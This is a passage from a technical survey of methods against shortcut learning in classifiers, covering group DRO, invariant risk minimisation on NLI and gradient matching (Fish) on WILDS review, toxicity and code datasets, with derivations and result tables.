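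A small labelled set may be enough for this. On Waterbirds, JTT did as well with a tenth of the validation data (119 images) as with all of it, but lost about ten points with a twentieth. The labels also don't have to match the shortcut exactly. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues hid the true attribute, gender, and defined 64 groups using whether the person wore lipstick and four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still reached 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct attribute and 37.8% for standard training. Both experiments used images, and in both the developers already had a good idea of what the shortcut was.

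## Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on natural language inference

Group DRO allows a model to keep using negation words as long as no known group does too badly. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to make the model ignore every feature whose link with the label changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that worst-case training cannot achieve this because, under some technical conditions, it amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses. In their regression example, a model trained to minimise any such average still puts a large weight on $X_2$, the consequence of $Y$. It works for noise levels between the two in training, whereas IRM is meant to work outside that range too.

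### The two-level objective

IRM treats a model as two parts, a representation $\Phi$ that turns the input into features and a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. In BERT, $\Phi$ corresponds to the network that computes $C$, and $w$ to the matrix $W$. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\; \text{for every } e$$

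The first half of the IRM objective is ordinary training. The constraint requires a single classifier on top of the features to be optimal for each environment separately. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means the expected label for a given set of features must be the same in every environment where those features occur.

In the regression example, the best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone is 0.952 when the noise variance is 10 and 0.976 when it is 20, so no single coefficient is optimal in both environments. With $X_1$ alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both. A representation that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, since the best prediction is then zero in every environment. The objective includes the losses to rule out such useless solutions.

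### From a constraint to a penalty

Checking the constraint exactly would mean fitting a new classifier in every environment each time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1. Doubling the features and halving the classifier's weights leaves the predictions unchanged, so they could fix the classifier and let $\Phi$ do all the learning. They fixed it at the number 1.0, and $\Phi$ became the whole model, including its final layer:

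$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here $w$ multiplies all the model's scores. The model is underconfident in an environment if multiplying its scores by 1.1 would lower the loss there, and overconfident if multiplying them by 0.9 would. The gradient is zero when neither change would help, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for a non-zero gradient.

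### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on a task built from the MNIST digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The shape of the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three environments.

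After training on the pooled data, a model that looks only at colour gives the label that the colour predicts a probability of 0.85, which corresponds to a score of $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$. If the colour is right in a share $a$ of an environment's images, the gradient in that environment is $1.73 \times (0.85 - a)$. This is 0.087 in the first environment, where the model is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident. The squared gradients add up to 0.015.

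A model that uses only shape gives the label it predicts a probability of 0.75, which is correct in both environments, so its penalty is zero. Its loss is 0.562 per environment, compared with an average of 0.423 for the colour model. The difference summed over the two environments is 0.279, so the IRMv1 objective is lower for the shape model only when $\lambda$ is above about 19. The value of $\lambda$ has to be large because the penalty is small even for a model that relies entirely on the shortcut.

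| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible model that uses only shape | 75% | 75% |

The standard model uses both cues but follows the colour when they conflict. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to two binary variables and calculated the best predictions under squared error, on a scale from −1 to 1. The standard model's prediction has a magnitude of 0.89 when shape and colour agree, and leans towards the colour by 0.31 when they disagree. IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than the standard model's in training and 49.8 points higher in the test environment, where it was still six points below the model that could not see colour.

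This result depends on the flipped labels. Without them, shape would predict the label almost perfectly, and a model trained in the standard way would gain much less from using colour.

### Planted and natural shortcuts in NLI

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tests IRM in three steps, moving from a toy problem to real NLI data. Each experiment had two training environments of equal size. As a matched baseline, a standard model trained on the same examples with $\lambda = 0$. The paper defines a shortcut's prevalence as the share of all examples that contain it, and its strength as the share of those examples in which it points to the right label.

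In the toy task, the premise and the hypothesis were single letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if the letters matched. Dranker and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, then added a second letter to each hypothesis. The added letter agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, but it was always wrong in the test.

The next step was to fine-tune the smaller BERT on all of SNLI, about 549,000 examples, with an artificial token in front of every hypothesis. Each label had its own token, and the token matched the true label for 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other.

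Natural shortcuts were harder to handle, because a researcher cannot attach or remove them at will. Dranker and colleagues worked with two: the hypothesis wording in SNLI, and word overlap in MultiNLI, where a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise is more likely to be entailed. For each shortcut they trained a separate model that could see only the shortcut: a BERT model that read only the hypothesis, or a small network that received measures of word overlap. They then sorted the training examples by that model's predictions:

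- If its probabilities were close to equal for all labels, they counted the example as free of the shortcut.
- If it confidently picked the right label, the example was "bias aligned".
- If it confidently picked a wrong label, the example was "bias misaligned".

Sampling from these three sets produces environments of any strength and prevalence. For example, 70,000 aligned and 30,000 misaligned examples give a strength of 0.7, and adding 25,000 examples without the shortcut brings the prevalence to 0.8. The main experiments used strengths of 0.7 and 0.9, with an average prevalence of 0.82 for hypothesis wording and 0.52 for word overlap. The training sets had about 305,000 and 245,000 examples.

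| Shortcut | Test examples | Standard fine-tuning | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added letter, toy task | Shortcut always wrong | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Added token, SNLI | Token right in 80% | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| | Token right in 33% | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| | Token never right | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Hypothesis wording, SNLI | Aligned | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| | Without the shortcut | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| | Misaligned | 62.6% | 65.1% |
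| Word overlap, MultiNLI | Aligned | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| | Without the shortcut | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| | Misaligned | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The word-overlap rows give macro F1, a score out of 100 that counts each label equally, because Dranker and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, leaving two classes of uneven size.

IRM solved the toy task completely, but its gains were much smaller with BERT. A BERT model trained on SNLI without the added tokens scored 88.9% on the test set where the token was never right. Standard fine-tuning scored 9.8 points lower, and IRM recovered 4.3 of those points. The real content of an SNLI pair predicts its label about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the token, so the standard model relied less on the token than the digit model did on colour. The IRM model still relied partly on the token.

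With natural shortcuts, IRM gained 2.5 points on misaligned examples when the shortcut was hypothesis wording and 1.5 when it was word overlap, averaged over five random seeds. The first gain is about twice its standard error, but the second is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. The misaligned examples may also be inherently harder, since all five annotators agreed on the label for 38% of them, compared with 60% of the aligned ones.

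With hypothesis wording as the shortcut, IRM lost 6.0 points on the aligned examples and gained 2.5 on the misaligned ones. It would therefore beat standard fine-tuning on examples with the shortcut only if the shortcut were wrong in more than about 70% of them. On a test set with the same mixture as the training data, IRM would score about four points below standard fine-tuning.

Dranker and colleagues also tested the models on two NLI test sets by other researchers. One of them, HANS, contains pairs in which high word overlap is often misleading, such as a premise and hypothesis that differ only in who did what to whom. Both models labelled nearly all the non-entailed pairs as entailed, and IRM did slightly worse than standard fine-tuning. This failure is unsurprising for standard fine-tuning, but IRM might have been expected to do better because the environments in its experiment varied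 word overlap specifically. However, IRM's gain on the misaligned MultiNLI examples had come from entailed pairs with little overlap, and it had become worse on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, which HANS tests.

### Strength, prevalence and data size

Dranker and colleagues then changed one property of the training data at a time and measured performance on misaligned examples.

IRM improved as more of the training examples contained the shortcut. When the shortcut was an added token, IRM overtook standard fine-tuning only if a large share of the examples contained the token. A likely reason is that examples without the shortcut contribute no information to the penalty about whether the shortcut is stable.

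A stronger shortcut hurt standard fine-tuning in all three settings. IRM's performance stayed roughly level with the added token and fell more slowly than standard fine-tuning's with the natural shortcuts, so its advantage over standard fine-tuning grew. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues warn that IRM's performance can fall dramatically when the shortcut is very strong. The two findings are compatible because IRM can get worse and still beat a baseline that gets worse faster.

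IRM was less stable with less training data. With natural shortcuts, standard fine-tuning outperformed IRM on the smaller training sets. For the word-overlap shortcut, IRM did better only on the largest training set tested, which had about 150,000 examples.

Some IRM runs on the reduced natural datasets also collapsed, with accuracy near chance even on the training data, so a developer can spot and discard them without out-of-distribution data. The collapsed models appear to have learnt a representation that carries no information, which has a penalty of zero. In theory the loss term should prevent this, but Dranker and colleagues trained with $\lambda = 1$ for one epoch and $\lambda = 10{,}000$ for the next four, and at that weight the penalty can dominate the loss term.

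In the digit example, the shape-only model's gradient on a batch of 256 images from one environment is not exactly zero, because the share of images that shape classifies correctly varies from batch to batch. The typical error in the gradient is about 0.03, and squaring it and multiplying by 10,000 gives a penalty of about 9. A model that always outputs a score of zero has no such error, and its loss is only 0.13 higher than the shape-only model's. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest multiplying gradients from two independent batches, which removes the error on average, though not in any single step.

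### Theoretical objections

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM works when the data are linear combinations of hidden variables, but their theorem requires more training environments for larger representations. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, gave sharper conditions for classification. In their model, a label $y$ of +1 or −1 generates two sets of features, each normally distributed:

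$$x = f(z_c, z_e), \qquad z_c = y\,\mu_c + \sigma_c\,\varepsilon_c, \qquad z_e = y\,\mu_e + \sigma_e\,\varepsilon_e$$

Here $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_e$ are independent standard normal noise, and $f$ combines the features into the input. The features $z_c$ are related to the label in the same way in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ differ between environments. The learner observes $x$ but not the features, and has unlimited data labelled by environment. Let $E$ be the number of training environments and $d_e$ the number of environment-dependent features. If $f$ is linear, IRM finds the best model based on $z_c$ alone when $E > d_e$. When $E \le d_e$, its solution relies on the environment-dependent features, and a model that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the best model based on $z_c$ alone.

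If half of BERT's 768 features depended on the environment in this way, IRM would need at least 385 environments, and the NLI experiments used two. But Dranker and colleagues built their environments to differ mainly in one shortcut, and two environments are enough to meet the condition when only one feature depends on the environment.

For non-linear $f$, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model exists that has an almost optimal IRMv1 objective and behaves almost exactly like the right model on the training environments. On a test environment whose mean is far enough from the training means, this model makes the same predictions as a model from standard training on nearly all examples, and its accuracy is close to zero if the environment-dependent features have reversed their link with the label. The proof does not show that training would find this model. Kamath and colleagues add that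 the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so that the model can in effect identify which environment an example came from. Environments made by sampling the same crowd-written dataset in different proportions overlap heavily, but separate sources, such as formal book reviews and tweets, may not.

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure that does not depend on separate environments or limited data. In the two-variable version of coloured digits, they made shape the stronger cue. Shape was right 90% of the time in every environment, while colour was right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The table shows the squared-error losses.

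| Model | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any classifier allowed | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single number as classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The original constraint compares the model's classifier with every possible alternative. IRMv1 is based on a weaker version that checks only whether rescaling all the scores by a single number would help. Some models that use colour pass this check and have a lower training loss than the shape-only model, so the objective selects one of them. Kamath and colleagues show that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments. However, the three models in the table make the same yes-or-no predictions and differ only in their confidence, so the failure here would not affect accuracy.

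### Balancing the penalty against the loss

A small $\lambda$ lets the model keep the shortcut, and a large one can stop it from learning anything useful. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings for the coloured digits came from a random search over 50 combinations and included a $\lambda$ of about 91,257 that took effect after 190 warm-up steps. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original program worked on this task only if $\lambda$ jumped to its high value between about 200 and 300 steps, and worked poorly at every timing on an extended version of the task. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, made IRM steadier and removed the need for a jump. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) avoids the two-level problem by training one classifier per environment, each responding to the others,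 and reports similar or better accuracy with much less variation between runs.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats the average loss and the penalty as two separate goals to be balanced. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does better on one goal without doing worse on the other, and the set of such models forms a curve called the Pareto front. If the front bends inwards, adding the penalty to the loss with a fixed weight $\lambda$ cannot reach the models in the bend, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

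Chen and colleagues show that the problem is more basic in Kamath and colleagues' failure case, where the shape-only model is not on the front at all because a model that uses colour has both a lower average loss and a penalty of zero. Tuning therefore cannot make IRMv1 select the right model. To fix this, Chen and colleagues add a third goal, minimising the variance of the losses across environments, which comes from VREx, a method proposed by David Krueger and colleagues. The shape-only model has the same loss in every environment, so its variance is zero and it is back on the front. Chen and colleagues prove that the three goals together recover the right models for every two-variable problem in which the reliability of shape is constant.

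In Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example, the correct model uses only $X_1$. Its mean squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other because the noise in $Y$ differs, so an objective that required equal losses would penalise it. Kamath and colleagues similarly note that even a truly invariant model need not have the same loss in every environment.

The complete method, PAIR, adjusts the weights of the goals during training to reach a suitable point on the front. Chen and colleagues report that it performs well on six WILDS datasets. Their rule for choosing a model raised out-of-distribution performance by up to 10% on three datasets from DomainBed, an image benchmark. Neither benchmark includes NLI, so it is unclear whether PAIR would have prevented the collapsed runs or improved on the small gains that Dranker and colleagues found.

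### Counterfactual text

Counterfactual text can also make a shortcut unreliable. An editor either changes an example just enough to change its label, or changes a feature that should be irrelevant and keeps the label. The first kind of edit pairs the same shortcut with different labels, and the second pairs different surface features with the same label, which is the kind of variation IRM requires.

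Causal-Debias (Fan Zhou and colleagues, 2023) combines such changes with an invariance term in the loss. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, it separates the factors in a text that relate to demographic bias from those that determine the label. It intervenes on the bias factors across demographic groups, then fine-tunes the model on its task with the invariance loss. This reduced stereotypical associations while preserving task performance. However, someone must know the bias factors before training, so the method cannot be expected to remove shortcuts that nobody has identified.

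Training on constructed environments did not have the same benefit on counterfactual test data. Dranker and colleagues tested their SNLI models on examples whose premises editors had revised so that a model reading only the hypothesis could not do well. IRM reached 59.2% and standard fine-tuning 58.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### The case for IRM

Defenders of IRM accept many of these results but attribute them to the environments. Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM on the WILDS benchmark, whose environments are real domains that were not designed to expose a particular shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* argues that IRM works when the environments do expose a shortcut.

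Its main experiments used a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only a linear classifier on top. The shortcuts were planted words, a planted cue that shared a hidden cause with the label, or a biased selection of examples. Across nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, IRM beat standard training by 6.9 to 58.1 points on test data where the shortcut was reversed, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on in-distribution data. The gains appeared even when the shortcut's strength differed only slightly between the two training environments, and grew as the difference increased.

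The paper also tested a shortcut that occurs in real text. The task was to tell apart two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female, from online biographies. The paper resampled the data so that gender matched the usual pattern in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, and reversed the pattern in the test data. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, the hardest pair, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

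These gains are much larger than those Dranker and colleagues found, but the conditions favoured IRM. The experiments added wrong labels to the training data, at rates of 20% to 25% in the main tests, which weakened the real signal, as the flipped labels did for the digits. The value $\lambda = 100$ came from a search that compared accuracies on out-of-distribution data, which a developer facing an unknown shift would not have. Standard training did better in all 12 of the search's combinations with a hidden common cause, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all the IRM variants consistently did better.

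The frozen network is a further limitation, since standard practice is to fine-tune all the weights. The paper also notes that larger models may find ways to satisfy the penalty without generalising better. When text is written to fit a given label, as crowd workers did for SNLI and MultiNLI, the paper states that IRM is justified only if label proportions are the same in every environment. If the proportions differ, the best prediction for the same text also differs between environments, and a single classifier cannot be optimal in all of them.

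Even with well-designed environments, the penalty can remove useful information along with the shortcut. One test added actors' names to film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman's to positive reviews and Adam Sandler's to negative ones. When the name contradicted the review, IRM with $\lambda = 100$ raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1%. On the original reviews, without added names, it lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty, $\lambda = 10$, gave slightly better accuracy than standard training across all test conditions (74.5% compared with 73.9%), but left the model considerably more sensitive to the names than $\lambda = 100$ did.

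## Gradient matching (Fish) on product reviews and toxic comments

Fish changes how the training steps are taken, whereas IRM adds a penalty to the loss. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) reason that a feature that predicts the label in every environment should push the weights in the same direction in each of them, while a shortcut that works in only one environment should not. They therefore look for weights at which the environments' gradients agree, and Fish is a way of moving towards them that takes little compute.

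### When one step helps two environments

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ has average losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ in two environments, with gradients $G_1$ and $G_2$. A training step of size $\alpha$ on the first environment moves the weights to $\theta - \alpha G_1$. If the step is small, its effect on the second environment is

$$L_2(\theta - \alpha G_1) \approx L_2(\theta) - \alpha \, G_1 \cdot G_2$$

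The inner product $G_1 \cdot G_2$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. When it is positive, a gradient step that lowers the loss in one environment also lowers it in the other, and when it is negative, the step raises the other's loss.

Shi and colleagues build this into the objective, which they call inter-domain gradient matching (IDGM). For $S$ environments it is

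$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L_s(\theta) \; - \; \gamma \, \frac{2}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i<j} G_i \cdot G_j$$

The first term is the average loss over the environments, and the second is the average inner product between the gradients of each pair of environments, weighted by $\gamma$. The inner product can also grow because the gradients get longer, so Shi and colleagues divide by their lengths when they optimise the objective directly.

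Koyama and Yamaguchi proposed a related method that minimises the variance of the gradients between environments. If a model that relies on shortcuts has reached the lowest possible loss in every training environment, all its gradients are zero, so their variance is zero and the method leaves the model unchanged. IDGM can still prefer a different set of weights, where the loss is a little higher but the gradients are non-zero and point the same way. IDGM may therefore reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

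### The algorithm

Gradients are first derivatives of the loss, so minimising an objective that contains them requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Fish avoids computing them by taking ordinary steps in a particular order:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ into $\tilde\theta$.
2. Go through the environments in random order. For each one, draw a batch, compute its gradient $\tilde g$ at the copy's current weights, and update the copy: $\tilde\theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta - \alpha \tilde g$.
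3. Move the original weights part of the way towards the copy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta - \theta)$.

Steps 1 to 3 then repeat. When there are many environments, each round uses a random sample of them.

The inner product enters through step 2, because the second gradient is computed after the first step has already moved the copy. With two environments, let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the batch gradients at the starting weights and $H_2$ the matrix of second derivatives of the second batch's loss. The gradient that Fish actually uses for the second batch is approximately $g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$, so the copy's total movement is

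$$\tilde\theta - \theta \approx -\alpha (g_1 + g_2) + \alpha^2 H_2 g_1$$

In the opposite order, the last term would be $\alpha^2 H_1 g_2$. Since both orders are equally likely, the average is half the sum of the two, and $H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2$ is exactly the gradient of $g_1 \cdot g_2$ with respect to the weights. On average, then,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde\theta - \theta] \approx -\alpha (G_1 + G_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \nabla_\theta (G_1 \cdot G_2)$$

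The first part lowers the losses, as standard training does, and the second raises the inner product. Shi and colleagues prove that, as $\alpha$ shrinks, subtracting the standard part from Fish's update leaves a vector that points in the direction of the inner product's gradient.

The proof covers the direction of the extra term but not its size. Rearranging the last formula shows that Fish with two environments behaves like IDGM with $\gamma = \alpha/4$, so a small learning rate also makes the matching weak, and BERT-like models are usually fine-tuned with a learning rate of around $10^{-5}$. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, but Shi and colleagues say they followed the WILDS recipe for text, which uses AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step.

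If $\epsilon = 1$, the original weights are set to the copy's weights, and Fish becomes ordinary gradient descent on batches that each come from a single environment. Standard training also takes sequential steps, which raises the inner product between the gradients of successive batches. But its batches mix all the environments, so agreement between them doesn't imply agreement between environments.

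### The linear example

Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with a small dataset in which each example has four binary features and a binary label. They train on two environments and test on a third.

| Share of examples | Features, training environment 1 | Features, training environment 2 | Features, test environment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
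| 40% | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 in 30% of cases, otherwise 0 |

The first feature has the same relation to the label in all three environments. The second feature is a shortcut that works only in environment 1, and the third works only in environment 2.

A model that predicts 1 whenever the second or third feature is present gets the first two rows and 70% of the last row right in training, scoring 50 + 40 + 7 = 97%. Neither feature appears in the test environment, so the model gets the whole middle row wrong and scores 50 + 7 = 57%. A model that uses only the first feature gets 30% of the last row right, so it scores 50 + 40 + 3 = 93% in every environment. Standard training reached 97% in training and 57% in test, while Fish and direct optimisation of IDGM both reached 93% in each.

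The gradients of a logistic model with all weights at zero, which gives every example a probability of 0.5, show why. In environment 1, the gradient is −0.18 for the first feature's weight, −0.20 for the second's, 0 for the third's and fourth's, and 0.07 for the constant term. In environment 2, the values for the second and third features are swapped. The shortcut in each environment has the largest gradient there and a zero gradient in the other, so it contributes nothing to the inner product of the two gradients, which is $0.18^2 + 0.07^2 = 0.037$ and comes mostly from the first feature. A small gradient step on environment 1 therefore lowers the loss in environment 2 about half as fast as it lowers the loss in environment 1.

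Standard training ended with weights of 2.8, 3.3, 3.3 and 0.0, and Fish ended with 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.0. Fish gave the first feature the largest weight but did not completely remove the shortcuts. The printed weights do not exactly reproduce the accuracies, which follow from the mixture in the table. Fish's advantage depends on each environment having its own shortcut. If the second feature marked the label in both training environments, its gradients would align, and matching them would reinforce it.

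### How much the grouping matters

A larger synthetic task used images of squares and ovals. Each training environment had one colour for squares and another for ovals, while each test image had a colour chosen at random from those used in training. With 10 or more training environments, Fish classified over 90% of test images correctly. Standard training performed close to chance with up to 20 environments and reached 95% only with 40 or more, presumably because memorising so many colours was harder than learning the shapes. Fish ran about ten times as fast as direct optimisation of IDGM.

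Shi and colleagues tested whether the environments mattered by running Fish with batches drawn at random instead of by environment. Accuracy fell to that of standard training on the shapes task with ten environments (from 100% to 50%) and on OfficeHome, a set of object images in several styles (from 68.6% to 66.5%). On VLCS, another image set, accuracy was 77.7% with random batches and 77.6% with grouped ones. All five datasets in this test consisted of images, so it does not show how much the grouping contributes on text.

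They also tested a version of Fish with an adjustable weight on the matching term, where 0 gives the standard training update and 1 gives Fish. They tried several weights on six WILDS datasets and found little difference between them. If the weights they tried on text included some close to zero, most of Fish's gain there must come from something other than gradient matching.

### Amazon reviews

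In the Amazon dataset in WILDS, a model predicts a review's star rating (1 to 5) from its text, and each reviewer is an environment. Koh and colleagues trained on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and tested on 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people. They also held back reviews by 626 of the training reviewers to test the model on familiar reviewers.

The model is meant to work for nearly everyone, so the main score is its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which means it does worse for only a tenth of reviewers. After standard fine-tuning, DistilBERT's accuracy on unseen reviewers averaged 71.9% but ranged from 12% for one person to 100% for another, and was 53.8% at the 10th percentile. Some of this variation is chance, because each person contributes only 75 test reviews. Koh and colleagues calculate that the 10th percentile would still be only 65.4% if the model were equally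 likely to be right for every reviewer. Chance alone would therefore produce about 6.5 of the 18.1 points between the average and the 10th percentile.

The table gives accuracies, with the standard deviation across three training runs with different random seeds in brackets.

| Experiment | Method | Familiar reviewers, average | Familiar reviewers, 10th percentile | Unseen reviewers, average | Unseen reviewers, 10th percentile |
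|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Standard fine-tuning | 74.7% (0.1) | 57.3% (0.0) | 71.9% (0.1) | 53.8% (0.8) |
| | IRM | 72.9% (0.2) | 54.7% (0.0) | 70.5% (0.3) | 52.4% (0.8) |
| | Group DRO | 72.5% (0.3) | 55.8% (1.0) | 70.0% (0.5) | 53.3% (0.0) |
| Shi and colleagues | Standard fine-tuning | – | – | – | 53.3% (0.8) |
| | Fish | – | – | – | 53.3% (0.0) |

No method beat standard fine-tuning, and the differences at the 10th percentile are too small to rank the methods. Each reviewer has 75 test reviews, so a reviewer's accuracy can change only in steps of 1.3 points. Standard fine-tuning's 53.8% (0.8) would match three runs in which the 10th-percentile reviewer had 40, 40 and 41 reviews classified correctly. Group DRO's 53.3% (0.0) corresponds to 40 in every run, and IRM's 52.4% (0.8) to 39, 39 and 40.

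The averages are more precise, and they show that IRM and group DRO were less accurate than standard fine-tuning on both familiar and unseen reviewers. On unseen reviewers, IRM scored 1.4 points lower and group DRO 1.9 points lower, several times the spread between runs. On familiar reviewers, they scored 1.8 and 2.2 points lower.

On product reviews, Fish matched Shi and colleagues' own standard model. Their figures come from an earlier release of WILDS, with about a million training reviews by 5,008 people, so their rows in the table are comparable only with each other. They attribute the failure of Fish and similar methods on the reviews to the large number of environments. On iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from 324 cameras, Fish did worse than standard training, with an F1 score of 22.0 against 25.1.

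Another possible reason is that reviewers use the stars differently. In one example from the dataset, a reviewer gave five stars to shoes whose colour "fades very quickly", while another gave four stars to a product that works well but tilts forward. If reviewers differ in this way, the same text deserves different ratings from different people, no single classifier is best for everyone, and some of the disagreement between the reviewers' gradients is justified. Koh and colleagues also suggest that some people's text may be a poor guide to their ratings. Separating this from the effect of the shift would require training a model on the difficult reviewers themselves, and there are too few reviews per person for that.

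Such a check can make a large difference. In another WILDS dataset, where the task is to find wheat heads in photographs of fields, accuracy was 77.1% in the training regions and 51.2% in new ones. When Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training images with images from the new regions, accuracy there reached only 63.3%, while the original model scored 49.6% on the same test images. Roughly half of the apparent drop therefore came from the new regions being harder.

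### Toxic comments

CivilComments has 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing, and no article's comments appear in more than one of these sets. Koh and colleagues score a model on the group where it performs worst, out of 16 overlapping groups formed by combining each of eight identities with each of two labels.

In the table below, the in-distribution score is the average accuracy over all test comments, and the shifted score is the accuracy on the worst group. Koh and colleagues ran each method with five seeds, and Shi and colleagues with three. Standard deviations are again in brackets.

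| Experiment | Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Standard fine-tuning | 92.2% (0.1) | 56.0% (3.6) |
| | Toxic and non-toxic comments sampled equally | 89.8% (0.4) | 69.2% (0.9) |
| | Label and mention of Black identity sampled equally | 89.2% (0.6) | 66.2% (1.2) |
| | IRM | 88.8% (0.7) | 66.3% (2.1) |
| | Group DRO | 89.9% (0.5) | 70.0% (2.0) |
| Shi and colleagues | Standard fine-tuning | 92.5% (0.3) | 58.1% (1.7) |
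| | Group DRO (WILDS baseline) | 89.4% (0.3) | 70.4% (2.1) |
| | Fish | 91.4% (0.3) | 74.2% (0.5) |

Every method in the table improved the worst group by at least 10 points over standard fine-tuning, far more than the variation between runs. But most of these gains come from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments in training, rather than from the methods' own mechanisms. Toxic comments are a minority, and the standard model misses many of them. It recognised only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention a religion outside the dataset's main categories. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using information about identities, gained 13.2 points. Group DRO, which used information about whether a comment mentions Black people, gained 14.0 points, and the 0.8-point difference is within the variation between runs.

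Koh and colleagues' IRM program sampled equally often from four groups, defined by the label and whether the comment mentioned Black identity, and then added the penalty. The sampling alone reached 66.2%, and adding the penalty raised this to 66.3%. The sampling therefore accounted for nearly all of IRM's 10.3-point gain over standard fine-tuning.

Koh and colleagues based these groups on mentions of Black people because a model trained with group DRO on the two labels alone had its lowest accuracy on non-toxic comments, 72.2%, when they mentioned Black people. Using the finer groups slightly improved accuracy on comments that mention Black people but reduced it on some others, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. A model trained on 512 groups, one for each combination of the label and the eight identities, did about as well as the others.

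Fish has the best worst-group score, and its average accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of standard fine-tuning. Its worst-group lead of 3.8 points over group DRO is about three times the lead's standard error, assuming three runs for each method. The lead is less certain because the main results table in the same paper lists Fish at 72.8% instead of 74.2%. Runs with different seeds also use the same test comments, so their spread leaves out the error from sampling those comments. The group of toxic comments about other religions has 520 members, which alone gives an error of about two points for accuracies in this range.

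The comparison with standard fine-tuning also isn't fully matched. Shi and colleagues started Fish from a model that had already had standard fine-tuning, then sampled five environments for each round. Fish draws one batch from each sampled environment regardless of its size, so if it samples environments evenly, rarer identities get more weight than they do in standard fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues state that Fish, unlike the baselines, needed no special sampling on this dataset. A model trained on the same single-environment batches without the matching term would have been a more informative baseline, because much of the other methods' gain came from sampling.

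### The rest of WILDS

CivilComments was the only one of the ten WILDS datasets on which IRM or group DRO scored above standard training. On Py150, where a model completes Python code from unseen repositories, the standard model predicted 67.9% of class and method names correctly, compared with 65.9% for group DRO and 64.3% for IRM, with a spread between runs of 0.2 points or less. The standard model scored 75.4% on new files from familiar repositories, so its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on new repositories, and both methods made the drop larger.

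Shi and colleagues tested Fish on six of the ten datasets and reported that it scored best on four. On two of those, poverty mapping and tumour detection, its lead over standard training was no larger than the spread between runs. Its largest and clearest gain was on CivilComments.

### Choosing a model without the test distribution

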